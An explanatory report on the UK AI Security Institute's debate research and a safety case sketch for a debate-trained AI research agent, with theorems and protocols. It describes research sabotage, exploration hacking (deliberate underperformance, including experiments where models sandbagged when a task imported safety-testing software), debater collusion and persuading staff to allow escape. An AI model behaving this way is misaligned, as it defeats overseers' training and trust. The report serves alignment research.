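# The UK AI Security Institute's debate research and its sketch of an alignment safety case

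## What is debate between AI systems, and why did the UK's AI Security Institute take it up?

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge picks a winner, and the verdict determines each system's reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while they were at OpenAI. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government, made debate the starting point for a new programme on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

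Developers train models partly by having people grade outputs and rewarding the model for high grades. This works as long as people can tell good output from bad. Irving and colleagues placed tasks on a scale of difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks for a model to copy. They can't perform others but can still recognise success. For example, they may be unable to make a robot with awkward controls do a backflip, but they can tell when it has done one. On harder tasks, a person may check a finished answer and its explanation and still miss a flaw, so training rewards answers that look right to the grader, whether or not they are.

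Some work is hard for humans to check only because it is long. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right, but it would be too expensive to have an expert read a whole contract closely to produce one training label. Scalable oversight is the task of giving AI systems accurate training feedback on work that humans cannot check directly, and debate is one proposed way to do it.

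### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. After training, a user can skip the debate and use the opening answer. Irving and colleagues expected that a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most of the training debates, because human time is expensive.

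*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses a software example to show how debate makes the judge's task easier. One AI system writes a large code change and a second reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author defends the function by tracing it through on that input. The reviewer then disputes the author's account of one step, a call to an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now only has to check which version is installed, which is easy, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the change.

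In a recursive debate, the debaters split a claim into subclaims and follow only one of them at each step, until they reach something a human can judge. They can skip the others because of a rule that a single flaw in any part of an argument defeats it, however persuasive the other parts are. A debater who abandons one line of argument for another also loses. If both debaters play well, the one reviewing the argument will attack its weakest available point, and a successful defense of that point is some evidence for the whole argument.

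Irving and colleagues compared this with the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a single move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is good, because that depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations. But if a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two play to the end, the novice only has to count the score. One game follows a single path through the tree, but when both players are strong, it is evidence about the tree as a whole. Debates are harder to judge than finished games of Go, which can be scored without error by following the rules. Human judges tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a bias that Irving and colleagues listed among their reasons to worry.

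Debate rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they stated as their central claim. They thought experiments were needed to determine whether it holds in any given setting.

### What a limited judge can settle

There is a theorem behind the optimism. It comes from computational complexity, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they demand. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then asked what H could settle with different amounts of help:

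- Alone, H answers a question q by computing H(q). This covers the class P.
- If one AI system may supply a piece of evidence x, the answer is yes when there is an x with H(q, x) = 1. This covers NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them.
- If a second system may reply with y, the answer is yes when there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1. This reaches two steps above P in what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy.

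Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With a polynomial number of turns, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because a textbook result shows that any PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating chain of these phrases, and each turn of a debate handles one of them.

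Suppose one debater, Alice, gives a false count of the primes below a million. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and these have to add up to her total. At least one of them must therefore be false, and her opponent, Bob, picks out a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains, after about twenty rounds. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and test whether the last number is prime.

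Bob's job is much harder, because he must know the true counts to name the false half each time. The theorem assumes he can, since it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The result gives a reason to think that a weak judge need not limit what training can supervise, but no reason to think that real debaters could play well enough.

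In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues relaxed the assumption with protocols in which an honest debater wins with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. But the debaters must write out the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later explained that, in the software example, the author would have to document every piece of the code so completely that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism. Recursive debate avoids that work, but when the debaters have realistic limits, a dishonest one can build an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

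Theorems show how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out that these theorems fail when the work involves consulting a black box, and human judgement is a black box for this purpose. Making two provers compete avoids this problem. It may not be the only way, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents single-prover protocols for computations that consult a black box.

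The 2018 proposal included one small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images, but on only 74.4% when its opponent could change its answer during the game. These results favored honesty, but the experiment differed from debate's intended use, which is to help a judge oversee systems that reason better than it does. Here the debaters' advantage was that they saw more of the image, and they could not reveal false pixels as they could make false statements in a debate held in words.

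### Irving's move into government

Geoffrey Irving worked on debate at OpenAI, where he led the Reflection Team, then at Google DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team, and then in the civil service. Before joining OpenAI, he co-led a theorem-proving project at Google Brain and worked at the film studio Pixar, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. Hogarth (2024), the institute's chair, announced in the progress report *AI Safety Institute* that Irving was joining as research director. Irving started that April and later became chief scientist.

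Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he made the switch because safety research was moving too slowly relative to AI and too few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. At the time, most of the institute's technical work was testing models for dangerous capabilities and testing the safeguards on them. Irving instead focused on how anyone could argue that a much stronger model was safe. He recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that such arguments took up roughly 80% of his technical advising at the start.

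When he joined, the institute was called the AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to national security and crime and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle added that the institute's work would not change. The alignment agenda appeared three months later.

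### Safety cases as a way to plan research

The agenda rests on the safety case, an idea from older safety-critical industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* explained in 2024 why AI would need more elaborate ones. While a model is too weak to cause a severe harm, such as irreversible loss of human control, capability tests are enough to make the case. Once a model is strong enough, the developer has the harder task of showing that it will not cause the harm even though it could. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that cases for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs.

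A safety case sketch lays out the argument and leaves some of the evidence to be supplied. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) produced one for a system trained by debate. It rests on four claims about the system's training, its incentives, its behaviour in use and the harm its mistakes could do. They said plainly that current techniques do not make the argument strong, which was acceptable because their aim was to find the gaps.

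UK AISI described the plan in a post that accompanied the agenda. The team would take a promising alignment method, sketch a safety case for it, and look for gaps. It would restate those gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science, then find and fund experts in those fields who were not working on alignment. The team argued that alignment researchers struggle to see which problem matters most, because the answer depends on what everyone else is doing, so they tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. A map of the whole argument would let many people work on separate parts at once. The team estimated that the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as the field had. In the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, UK AISI promised to "dramatically scale up" research on debate.

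Safety engineers may find this an odd use of safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, and neglect the method's purpose in other industries, which is to manage hazards throughout a system's life. This seems a fair criticism of how a company might one day certify a product, but it has less force against the team's immediate aim of deciding what research to fund.

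### Why honesty, and why guarantees

The team chose honesty as the property to aim for. Its main reason was that a superintelligent system could hardly be safe while hiding safety-relevant information, and many routes to large-scale harm involve deception. An honest system would also be useful because people could ask it whether a proposed action might cause harm, or have it work on the rest of alignment without fearing sabotage. Honesty is easier to define than most of what people want from AI. UK AISI noted that it can sometimes be verified, and that several other research programmes already aim for something similar.

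The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, but correctness is more demanding than honesty, since an honest researcher can be wrong. The team acknowledged in its agenda that debate currently targets correctness. It listed a better definition of honesty among its open problems, hoping that a less demanding target would need weaker assumptions.

As evidence, the Institute wanted an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training process yields a stated property if given enough data, time and model capacity. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk given a fortnight before the agenda came out, Pfau (2025) placed this between two alternatives. The first is to test models on sets of questions and hope that the results carry over to tasks nobody can grade. Tests cannot cover every case in advance, and those run on today's models may reveal little about much stronger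 ones. The second is full verification, a proof that a particular model meets its specification on every possible input, which Pfau thought the best outcome imaginable but probably too hard. The middle course is to prove that a system is honest once training has settled at the game's optimum, and to gather evidence that training got there.

Such a proof would typically still allow the system to fail on a small fraction of cases. UK AISI warned that learning theory treats those failures as random, when a capable model might choose them strategically. The second half of the argument is missing, because a model could avoid certain high-reward behaviours in training so that training never reinforces them. The team calls this exploration hacking.

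One commenter on the agenda post did not expect debate to work but was glad of the agenda, because starting from debate had led the team to subproblems that would be useful anyway. Pfau had made a similar point in the talk, saying that starting from another oversight method should lead to much the same subproblems. The commenter worried about concepts that are hard to define before applying them, such as systematic human error, meaning the mistakes that judges make reliably on certain questions. If people are modelled in enough detail, the commenter argued, every error might count as systematic. Such a broad concept would take in the whole alignment problem, and researchers might do better to study how AI systems could safely learn it.

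Replying for the team, a researcher agreed that it mattered for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. The exercise had also suggested that exploration hacking might be a larger share of the problem than the researcher had thought, which was encouraging because it might be tractable. On human error, the researcher proposed replacing a detailed model of people with the assumption that judges are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions. The debate would then be designed to detect whether errors on the most damaging questions could change the answer, and to report uncertainty if they could. This keeps the account of human error simple, but someone still has to show that the fraction is small, and the researcher acknowledged that this remains a big assumption about humans.

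## How would debate training support an argument that an AI system is safe?

A safety case concerns a particular system in a particular setting, so Buhl and colleagues chose both, along with a harm to rule out. Their system is a language-model agent that does AI research inside an AI company slightly better than people do. One copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, such as how a computer-using agent should cache its context, and let it use the machines as it likes for perhaps 12 hours, long enough to replace one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy only advises researchers as they plan and brainstorm. It can't run code, and the developers log and monitor its conversations. Questions that depend on value judgements are off limits.

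The safety case addresses research sabotage, in which the agent might fake data, run misleading experiments or slip bugs into code so that the company believes something false. Buhl and colleagues don't work out the similar arguments needed for two other dangers, malicious code and escape from the datacentre. The advice-only copy needs a separate argument because it could manipulate or blackmail the researchers it talks to.

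The case against sabotage has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Online training, which means continuing to train the system on its own work while it is deployed, keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
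4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues divide each claim into smaller ones until they reach something that evidence could support. They also list defeaters, which are hypothetical claims that would undermine the evidence if true. In two places they had no evidence to offer, so they left the evidence box blank.

### Did training reach the equilibrium?

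A policy here is the way a model debates across all debates, as determined by its weights. The claim about equilibrium holds only if models that play at equilibrium are possible with realistic computing power and training has converged to that equilibrium.

A proof would have to establish that such models are possible by showing that the debater who checks an argument needs at most a polynomial factor more computation than the one who makes it. Evidence that training has settled, such as rewards that level off and outputs that look reasonable, is easier to get. But a model can also settle where only a large change would help. Buhl and colleagues cite a theoretical result as evidence that training could find the global equilibrium in a reasonable time. In games where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, a computer can find the equilibrium quickly if every situation fits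 in a table. Debates between language models don't fit in a table, and Buhl and colleagues call the evidence weak. They add that spelling out what a model has learned from many examples may take an enormous argument.

Buhl and colleagues' main worry is exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries, so a debater that never uses a good counterargument, perhaps to hide it from people, will never learn to use it. They say it is "mostly a hunch" that this is the most likely way for training to reach the wrong result, and exploration hacking is one of the two blank boxes. Training might also get stuck for ordinary reasons, and they have no good evidence against that. The model might also manipulate how training updates its weights, but they assume a slightly superhuman system couldn't do this.

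To rule out exploration hacking, the safety case sketch calls for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody knows how to get one. The sketch suggests training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or taking the best of many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the debater should have found. It also suggests freezing one debater, Alice, while continuing to train her opponent, Bob, and counting it as evidence against exploration hacking if Alice's reward hardly falls. An obvious weakness of this test is that Bob could hold back during the extra training too.

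The same guarantee is meant to address collusion. In comments on UK AISI's forum version of the sketch, one of its authors explained that a debater that deliberately ignores a flaw in its opponent's argument could have earned more reward by pointing it out, so evidence that no such gains remain is evidence against collusion. The sketch says little about collusion between the debaters and the model that simulates the human judge. The author hoped that this model, which only needs human-level ability in a narrow area, would be too weak to hack its own exploration.

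A commenter on the same post objected that this requirement contains most of the alignment problem. Suppose an AI knows a password that people could check but that random guessing would never find. A complete solution to exploration hacking would have to make the AI reveal it. But developers who could make an AI reveal anything it knows that they can verify would already be close to aligning it. The commenter thought it was very doable to handle some cases at some levels of capability, but objected to relying on a solution for every case.

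The commenter also expected trouble from models that were not deliberately holding back. The tree of possible debates is exponentially large, so debaters may miss the good arguments. They would probably also keep improving with more training, in which case a developer could not tell from their scores when they were good enough. This weakens the easiest piece of evidence in the sketch, that rewards have levelled off.

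In the sketch, Buhl and colleagues defend targeting an exploration guarantee by comparing it with "scheming", which is hard even to define. An exploration guarantee concerns performance against a known objective, which is a good reason to prefer it as a research problem. But a well-defined problem can still be very hard, as in the password example.

### What experiments have found about exploration hacking

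Exploration hacking was still hypothetical in 2025. Jang, Falck and colleagues produced it deliberately in *Exploration Hacking* (2026), citing debate-based safety cases among their reasons. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to underperform on chosen tasks, then tried to recover its ability with reinforcement learning. On four-way multiple-choice questions about biology, a model that had learned to pick any wrong answer recovered from 25% to over 50% accuracy. One that had learned to pick the shortest answer didn't improve, because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and can't improve the model if they all earn the same reward.

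In a coding experiment, the model underperformed only when a task imported Inspect, UK AISI's software for safety tests. It passed about 65% of test cases without the import and about 20% with it, and reinforcement learning did not close the gap.

Jang and colleagues could detect these models, partly because the models reasoned openly about underperforming. Fine-tuning on examples of good work also reversed the behaviour, within about 100 steps in the coding case. That remedy is harder to apply to work that people can't demonstrate. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, which Buhl and colleagues cite, suggests training debaters to point out flaws that people have planted or already know about. It warns that this training might not bring out criticisms that no human could have made.

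Some leading models deliberately underperformed even though they had not been fine-tuned to do so. Jang and colleagues told models including Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about their supposed training. The models rarely underperformed to avoid being updated when the prompt gave little detail, but some did when it gave more. In another test, 12 models had to discover the information in files. A judge model classed 17.9% of their responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23.3% when they contained the most. Many models reasoned about the training without acting on it. Stronger models have since replaced those tested.

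In *Exploration Hacking in AI Debate* (2026), Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied the problem in debate itself. They first fine-tuned a critic to accept false answers about health even when it knew the right ones, so that it caught only 8% of the false answers. They then trained the critic with judges of varying reliability. Under a judge that penalised every missed false answer, it was catching about 74% by the end and still improving, while a critic without the fine-tuning had levelled off near 90%. The gap widened as the judge became less reliable, which is a particular concern for debate because it is meant to work with weak judges.

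In Brown and colleagues' second experiment, two copies of a model were instructed to underperform on health and then debated multiple-choice questions. Training restored their accuracy on other subjects but worked more slowly on health, and longer debates slowed it further. The debaters agreed with each other less often on health than elsewhere, which counts against the researchers' suspicion that they were colluding. The debaters also weren't subtle about underperforming, and the judges tended to penalise it.

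The cause was that progress on other subjects had stopped carrying over to health, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. When Brown and colleagues raised health's share to half, accuracy recovered as fast on health as on the other subjects. When they removed the instruction to underperform, training on the other subjects alone was almost enough to restore accuracy on health.

A test that looked only for skilful withholding would therefore have missed the problem. In a companion post, *A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking*, Brown, Kirch and colleagues list five conditions for reinforcement learning to remove a behaviour: training must include situations that trigger it, the model must sometimes do something else, the difference must affect the reward, the reward must change the model, and the change must carry over to new cases. Any of these can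 fail without the model acting strategically. This supports the way Buhl and colleagues framed their guarantee, because debaters who do badly on health are forgoing reward whatever the reason, and evidence about forgone reward should reveal it. The experiments used small models instructed or trained to misbehave, so they provide little evidence of how often the problem would arise unprompted.

### Why would good play produce correct answers?

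An exploration guarantee is only as useful as the reward, because if the judge rewards the wrong things, a model that explores more will find better ways to exploit the judge's mistakes. The claim that debate rewards correct answers is hard to test directly, because debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't check.

Buhl and colleagues avoid this problem with an imaginary computation they call M. It constructs every possible argument and counterargument, follows each one to the end, and asks a simulated human judge about every final point. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate goes six levels deep, M needs a million judgements, while a recursive debate follows a single path and needs one. On real questions, M would need far too much computation to run. They argue that debate at equilibrium gives almost the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

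Debate might fail to match M mainly because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. M would expose the flaw by examining everything, but a debate could miss it. Buhl and colleagues were counting on prover-estimator debate, a then-unpublished protocol, to solve this. They would want a proof that whichever protocol a developer uses approximates M.

M might also be wrong. Some truths come from long experience and are hard to defend step by step; a researcher's judgement about which project is promising may be an example. This would limit the questions that debate can answer. It would be worse if M accepted false conclusions. A debater could define a term differently in two subclaims, and judges who see only the final points would not notice. Some protocols penalise such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

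The human judgements that M relies on must also be good. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. The model that simulates the judges might also misrepresent them on purpose. Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, and tests to show that the simulator can't deceive in this way. They expect this to be among the hardest parts of the case.

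The second blank box concerns stability. Training reaches only an approximate equilibrium, so debate reproduces M with small errors, which must not change the conclusion. In prover-estimator debate, the system doesn't answer questions that fail this condition, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe.

Another commenter on the forum post doubted that debate could settle the most important decisions, such as whether to deploy the next AI system. That choice depends on how the whole world would respond, and it is hard to see how a debate could approximate a proof of that. Limiting the agent to technical research avoids some of this difficulty, but people would then have to make those decisions without its help.

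The claim about incentives has some experimental support. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training in which one model solves a mathematics problem, a second criticises the solution, and a language model judges whether it is right. Training a single model with the same judge gave lower peak accuracy than training with the true answers, and debate recovered about 45% of the difference. But the judge read the whole transcript, so the experiment did not test whether following one path through a large argument gives the same result as M.

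### Can retraining keep the system honest?

A system that debated well in training may behave differently once deployed, either because the questions have changed or because it was only pretending during training. To address this, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the system throughout deployment. Every answer and action would be debated, on a question such as whether an action is the right next step, and the developers would retrain the system at regular intervals with the same reward as before.

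The idea of a low-stakes setting comes from *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021). In such a setting, a few bad decisions cannot cause unacceptable harm. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases corrects it, and the delay does little damage.

The argument puts a bound on the system's total loss compared with an aligned system. Let r be the largest loss that any one decision can cause, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss grows no faster than rk√T, up to a constant, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows. Debate is an imperfect objective because the system may still be wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, which adds a term rε′T to the bound. If the deployment becomes four times as long, the first term, which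 covers losses while the system adapts, doubles, but the second, which covers the remaining errors, quadruples. Retraining can keep the system from getting worse but may never remove the mistakes that the judge fails to notice.

Buhl and colleagues consider this part of the argument straightforward, provided developers retrain often enough and update every copy. They leave open what should count as a single action for an agent that can act freely inside a datacentre.

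### How much damage could the remaining errors do?

The last claim needs an estimate of Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research. Buhl and colleagues try to make Z large by checking the finished paper thoroughly. The developers train a version of the model as a checker, hold several debates about whether the paper contains false claims, and use the paper only if it passes every time. The developers then need to show that the agent is unlikely to make Z errors in one run. Buhl and colleagues propose calculating the expected number of errors, cautiously assuming that every error has the worst possible consequence.

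An example with numbers invented for this report shows why a low expected number of errors is not enough to make sabotage rare. Suppose the error rate ε is 0.001, a run contains 2,000 actions and sabotage takes ten errors. The expected number of errors per run is two. If errors are independent, ten or more occur in about one run in 20,000, or once in 27 years at two runs a day. But a system that can choose when to err could make no errors in four runs and ten in the fifth. It would still average two errors a run, but it could sabotage the research every two or three days. To make sabotage by such a system as rare as in the independent case, developers would need an error rate of one in four million. Retraining during a run might cut a burst of errors short, but only if the judge recognises them as errors.

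Errors could also add up across runs. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues list several ways it could fail. The system might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might make matching choices without communicating. A long series of papers might each contain statements that are true but slightly misleading. Online training could also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions than the developers estimated.

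One commenter on UK AISI's forum post expected the containment to fail more simply, with the debaters, the simulated judge or all of them together persuading somebody to let them out. The commenter also suspected that two superhuman debaters would compete to manipulate the judge. One of the sketch's authors conceded that the claim about low stakes was the weakest of the four, and that the sketch had put too little emphasis on the possibility that the safeguards would fail, either because the agent persuaded staff or because it tampered with its own training inside the datacentre. The author said they had spent less time on this claim because they eventually wanted to cover high-stakes settings, where the argument would look different.

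The two also disagreed about timing. The commenter saw little gap between an AI capable enough to really help and one that is radically superhuman. The author expected a period in which other security measures could contain the AI while debate caught its subtler sabotage. The sketch assumes a system from that period, so it is of little use if the period is very short.

### What happens when the stakes are high?

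When a few errors can cause a catastrophe, the claim that the setting tolerates errors is false by definition. The claim about online training also fails, because retraining comes after a mistake and the first mistake may be catastrophic. Developers would instead need evidence that the system was not faking good behaviour in training and would not change its behaviour in new situations.

Buhl and colleagues doubt that the most dangerous systems will ever work in low-stakes settings. They still think the argument is useful, because early systems under careful conditions might do the alignment research that later systems require. They also hope to extend the argument in two ways.

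One option is to apply debate before the system acts. The system would propose many candidate actions, and a process like online training would keep the error rate among them at ε. Choosing from many candidates could reduce the expected loss further. According to the safety case sketch, this might repair the claim about drift, but would only partly repair the claim that the remaining errors are tolerable.

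Buhl and colleagues also hope that evidence for the first two claims will support other parts of the argument. For example, a method developed to detect exploration hacking by finding situations in which a model would behave badly could also help developers build training data that resembles deployment. And if a theorem showed that a system errs at most a fraction ε of the time, they think people should take seriously the possibility that it is close to fully aligned. One possible reason is that human judges might make fewer mistakes on the questions where mistakes would be most harmful, so that the errors training misses would be mainly trivial. They call this plausible but offer no evidence for it, and a system that could choose its errors would look for harmful questions that judges still get wrong.

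## Can the rules of debate stop a system from winning with flaws nobody can find?

In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob could always name the false half because the theorem assumed he had unlimited computing power. If his computing power is limited, Alice can cheat. Suppose she wants a judge to believe that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She splits its possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong because the Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is composite, but the test doesn't find the factors. To win a recursive debate, he must pick a range that contains one, and RSA encryption relies on factoring such numbers being infeasible. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range where Alice's claim is true.

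Alice can't find the factors either, which makes this an obfuscated argument: both debaters know there is a flaw, and neither can locate it.

### Obfuscation in debates between people

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that the problem had come up in experiments with human debaters and judges. They had already changed the rules to stop evasive answers and shifting definitions, but as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could still build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

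In their recipe, a debater defending a false claim F chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. The debater defends each of them in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, one of which is false.

Honest arguments can look much the same to a judge as arguments with hidden flaws. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments. Each had about 30 claims before it was half finished, and the two sides' estimates for any final claim were never further apart than 100% and 96%. A judge would often have to be 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded debate could only verify arguments that were small enough to check by sampling, or robust enough to survive several mistakes. They believed many important decisions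 have no such argument behind them.

### Writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol in which Alice writes out her full argument, avoids obfuscation because Bob can go through the whole transcript. He points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

The problem is the length of the transcript. Brown-Cohen and Irving explained in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) that a model may have learned shortcuts that a person can't check directly. Suppose its reasoning takes a thousand steps, and each would take a thousand more to spell out for a person, making a full transcript of a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would write her thousand steps, Bob would pick one, and she would spell out only that one, for a total of two thousand. But if her steps are like the ranges in the prime example, Bob doesn't know which to pick,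 so the debate can't be shortened this way.

Brown-Cohen and Irving looked for a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. He could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy claims that it doesn't, Bob can reveal the factor. This works because anyone can make up a factoring problem with a known solution. But they found other problems, based on cryptographic hash functions, where it is infeasible to make up an instance with a known solution, so the idea doesn't work in general.

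In June 2025 Irving explained why theorems about a single prover fail when the problem includes human judgement, which is a black box. The proof of the best known, IP = PSPACE, turns the problem into algebra, replacing "and" with multiplication, and the verifier catches lies by evaluating polynomials at random values. The verifier would therefore need a person's answer to a question in which one bit is, say, 17 instead of 0 or 1, and no such answer exists. Debate's own theorem doesn't need algebra, so it still holds with a black box. Irving argued that any proof about oversight should too, a property complexity theorists call "relativising".

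Irving offered this only as a heuristic, and as a necessary but not sufficient condition. A black box can represent the limits of human judgement, but obfuscated arguments exploit the limits of the AI systems.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025, brings back recursion but gives Bob an easier job. He estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

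1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small opening reward, which is larger the more closely his estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability of being true.
3. The protocol compares Bob's first estimate with what his new probabilities imply. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she named the right direction, and loses if she named the wrong one.
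4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round starts from there with larger rewards.
5. In the last round, a human judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Alice's gains come entirely from Bob's losses. Suppose she has split a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, in which case his estimate is 0.1 too low. If she challenges the estimate as too low and a judge rules on the subclaim immediately, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. If she instead splits the subclaim into ten again, Bob spreads his 10% doubt over the new pieces and gives each a 99% chance, which is typically 0.01 too low. Larger rewards in later rounds don't help her, because the average is still zero.

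If Alice is honest and all ten subclaims are true, Bob's 90% is too low for each, and she gains 0.1 whichever one she picks. Bob might still take rewards from her for several rounds by lying consistently, but eventually he must contradict himself or face the judge. The rewards grow fast enough that her gain then outweighs her earlier losses.

### What the theorems promise

Write L(x) for the correct answer to question x, A(x) for Alice's answer, and c for the small opening reward. In outline, the main theorem has two halves:

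- **Completeness:** an honest Alice with a suitable argument earns at least about c on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** whatever Alice does, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average reward to about c × P[A(x) = L(x)], where P is the probability that her answer is correct.

Alice therefore loses part of c when she answers wrongly, and she can't win it back by obfuscating. The equilibrium theorem follows from the two halves. Suppose Alice commits to a strategy, Bob replies with nearly his best one, and Alice couldn't have done much better by committing to another. Then P[A(x) = L(x)] > 1 − 5ε. Here ε is a tolerance in the protocol, and 5ε corresponds to the error rate ε′ in the safety case's second claim. If ε is 0.001, Alice would be right on more than 99.5% of questions.

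The equilibrium theorem has demanding assumptions. There must be a stable argument for the correct answer that people could check piece by piece, and the judge must get the final piece right. Alice must know the correct answer to every subclaim in that argument. Bob must be able to draw on Alice's abilities, as he could if both were copies of one model, and must have more computing power than she does. Even then, the guarantee is an average over the questions used in training, so the better debater could still lose a particular debate.

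### Stability and its price

An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most δ in the probabilities of its subclaims can change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρδ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among drug studies, with ρ = 4. That value fits a case where at least a quarter of the studies would have to be wrong to change the verdict. If Bob gives each study a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a quarter or more are wrong is at most 4%, even if studies tend to fail together.

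A mathematical proof that needs all its steps is much more fragile. If a proof has ten steps, all correct, Bob can still assume that exactly one is wrong, give each a 90% chance of being right, and declare the proof certainly invalid. He is off by only 1/10 on each step but completely wrong about the conclusion, so ρ = q = 10. He gave the obfuscated argument the same probabilities, so the protocol doesn't distinguish it from the correct proof and lets him doubt both.

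Stability also determines how much training the method needs. After d rounds, the difference in reward between honest and dishonest play shrinks roughly as 1/ρ^d. If Bob picked subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate, it would shrink as 1/q^d. With q = 10 subclaims per round and d = 6 rounds, and ignoring constant factors, the difference shrinks to one part in 4,096 when ρ = 4, compared with one part in a million when Bob picks at random. When ρ = q, the two rates are the same and the method saves no training.

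The other drawback is Bob's size. To hold Alice's reward down, he needs probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist by starting Bob at even odds and correcting him each time one of Alice's possible tests detects a difference. The number of corrections is limited, which also limits Bob's size. But he has to track every combination of answers to q subclaims, so the bound on his size contains the factor 2^(3q). That factor is about a billion for q = 10, so q must stay small. Stability favors a larger q, because backup evidence takes extra subclaims.

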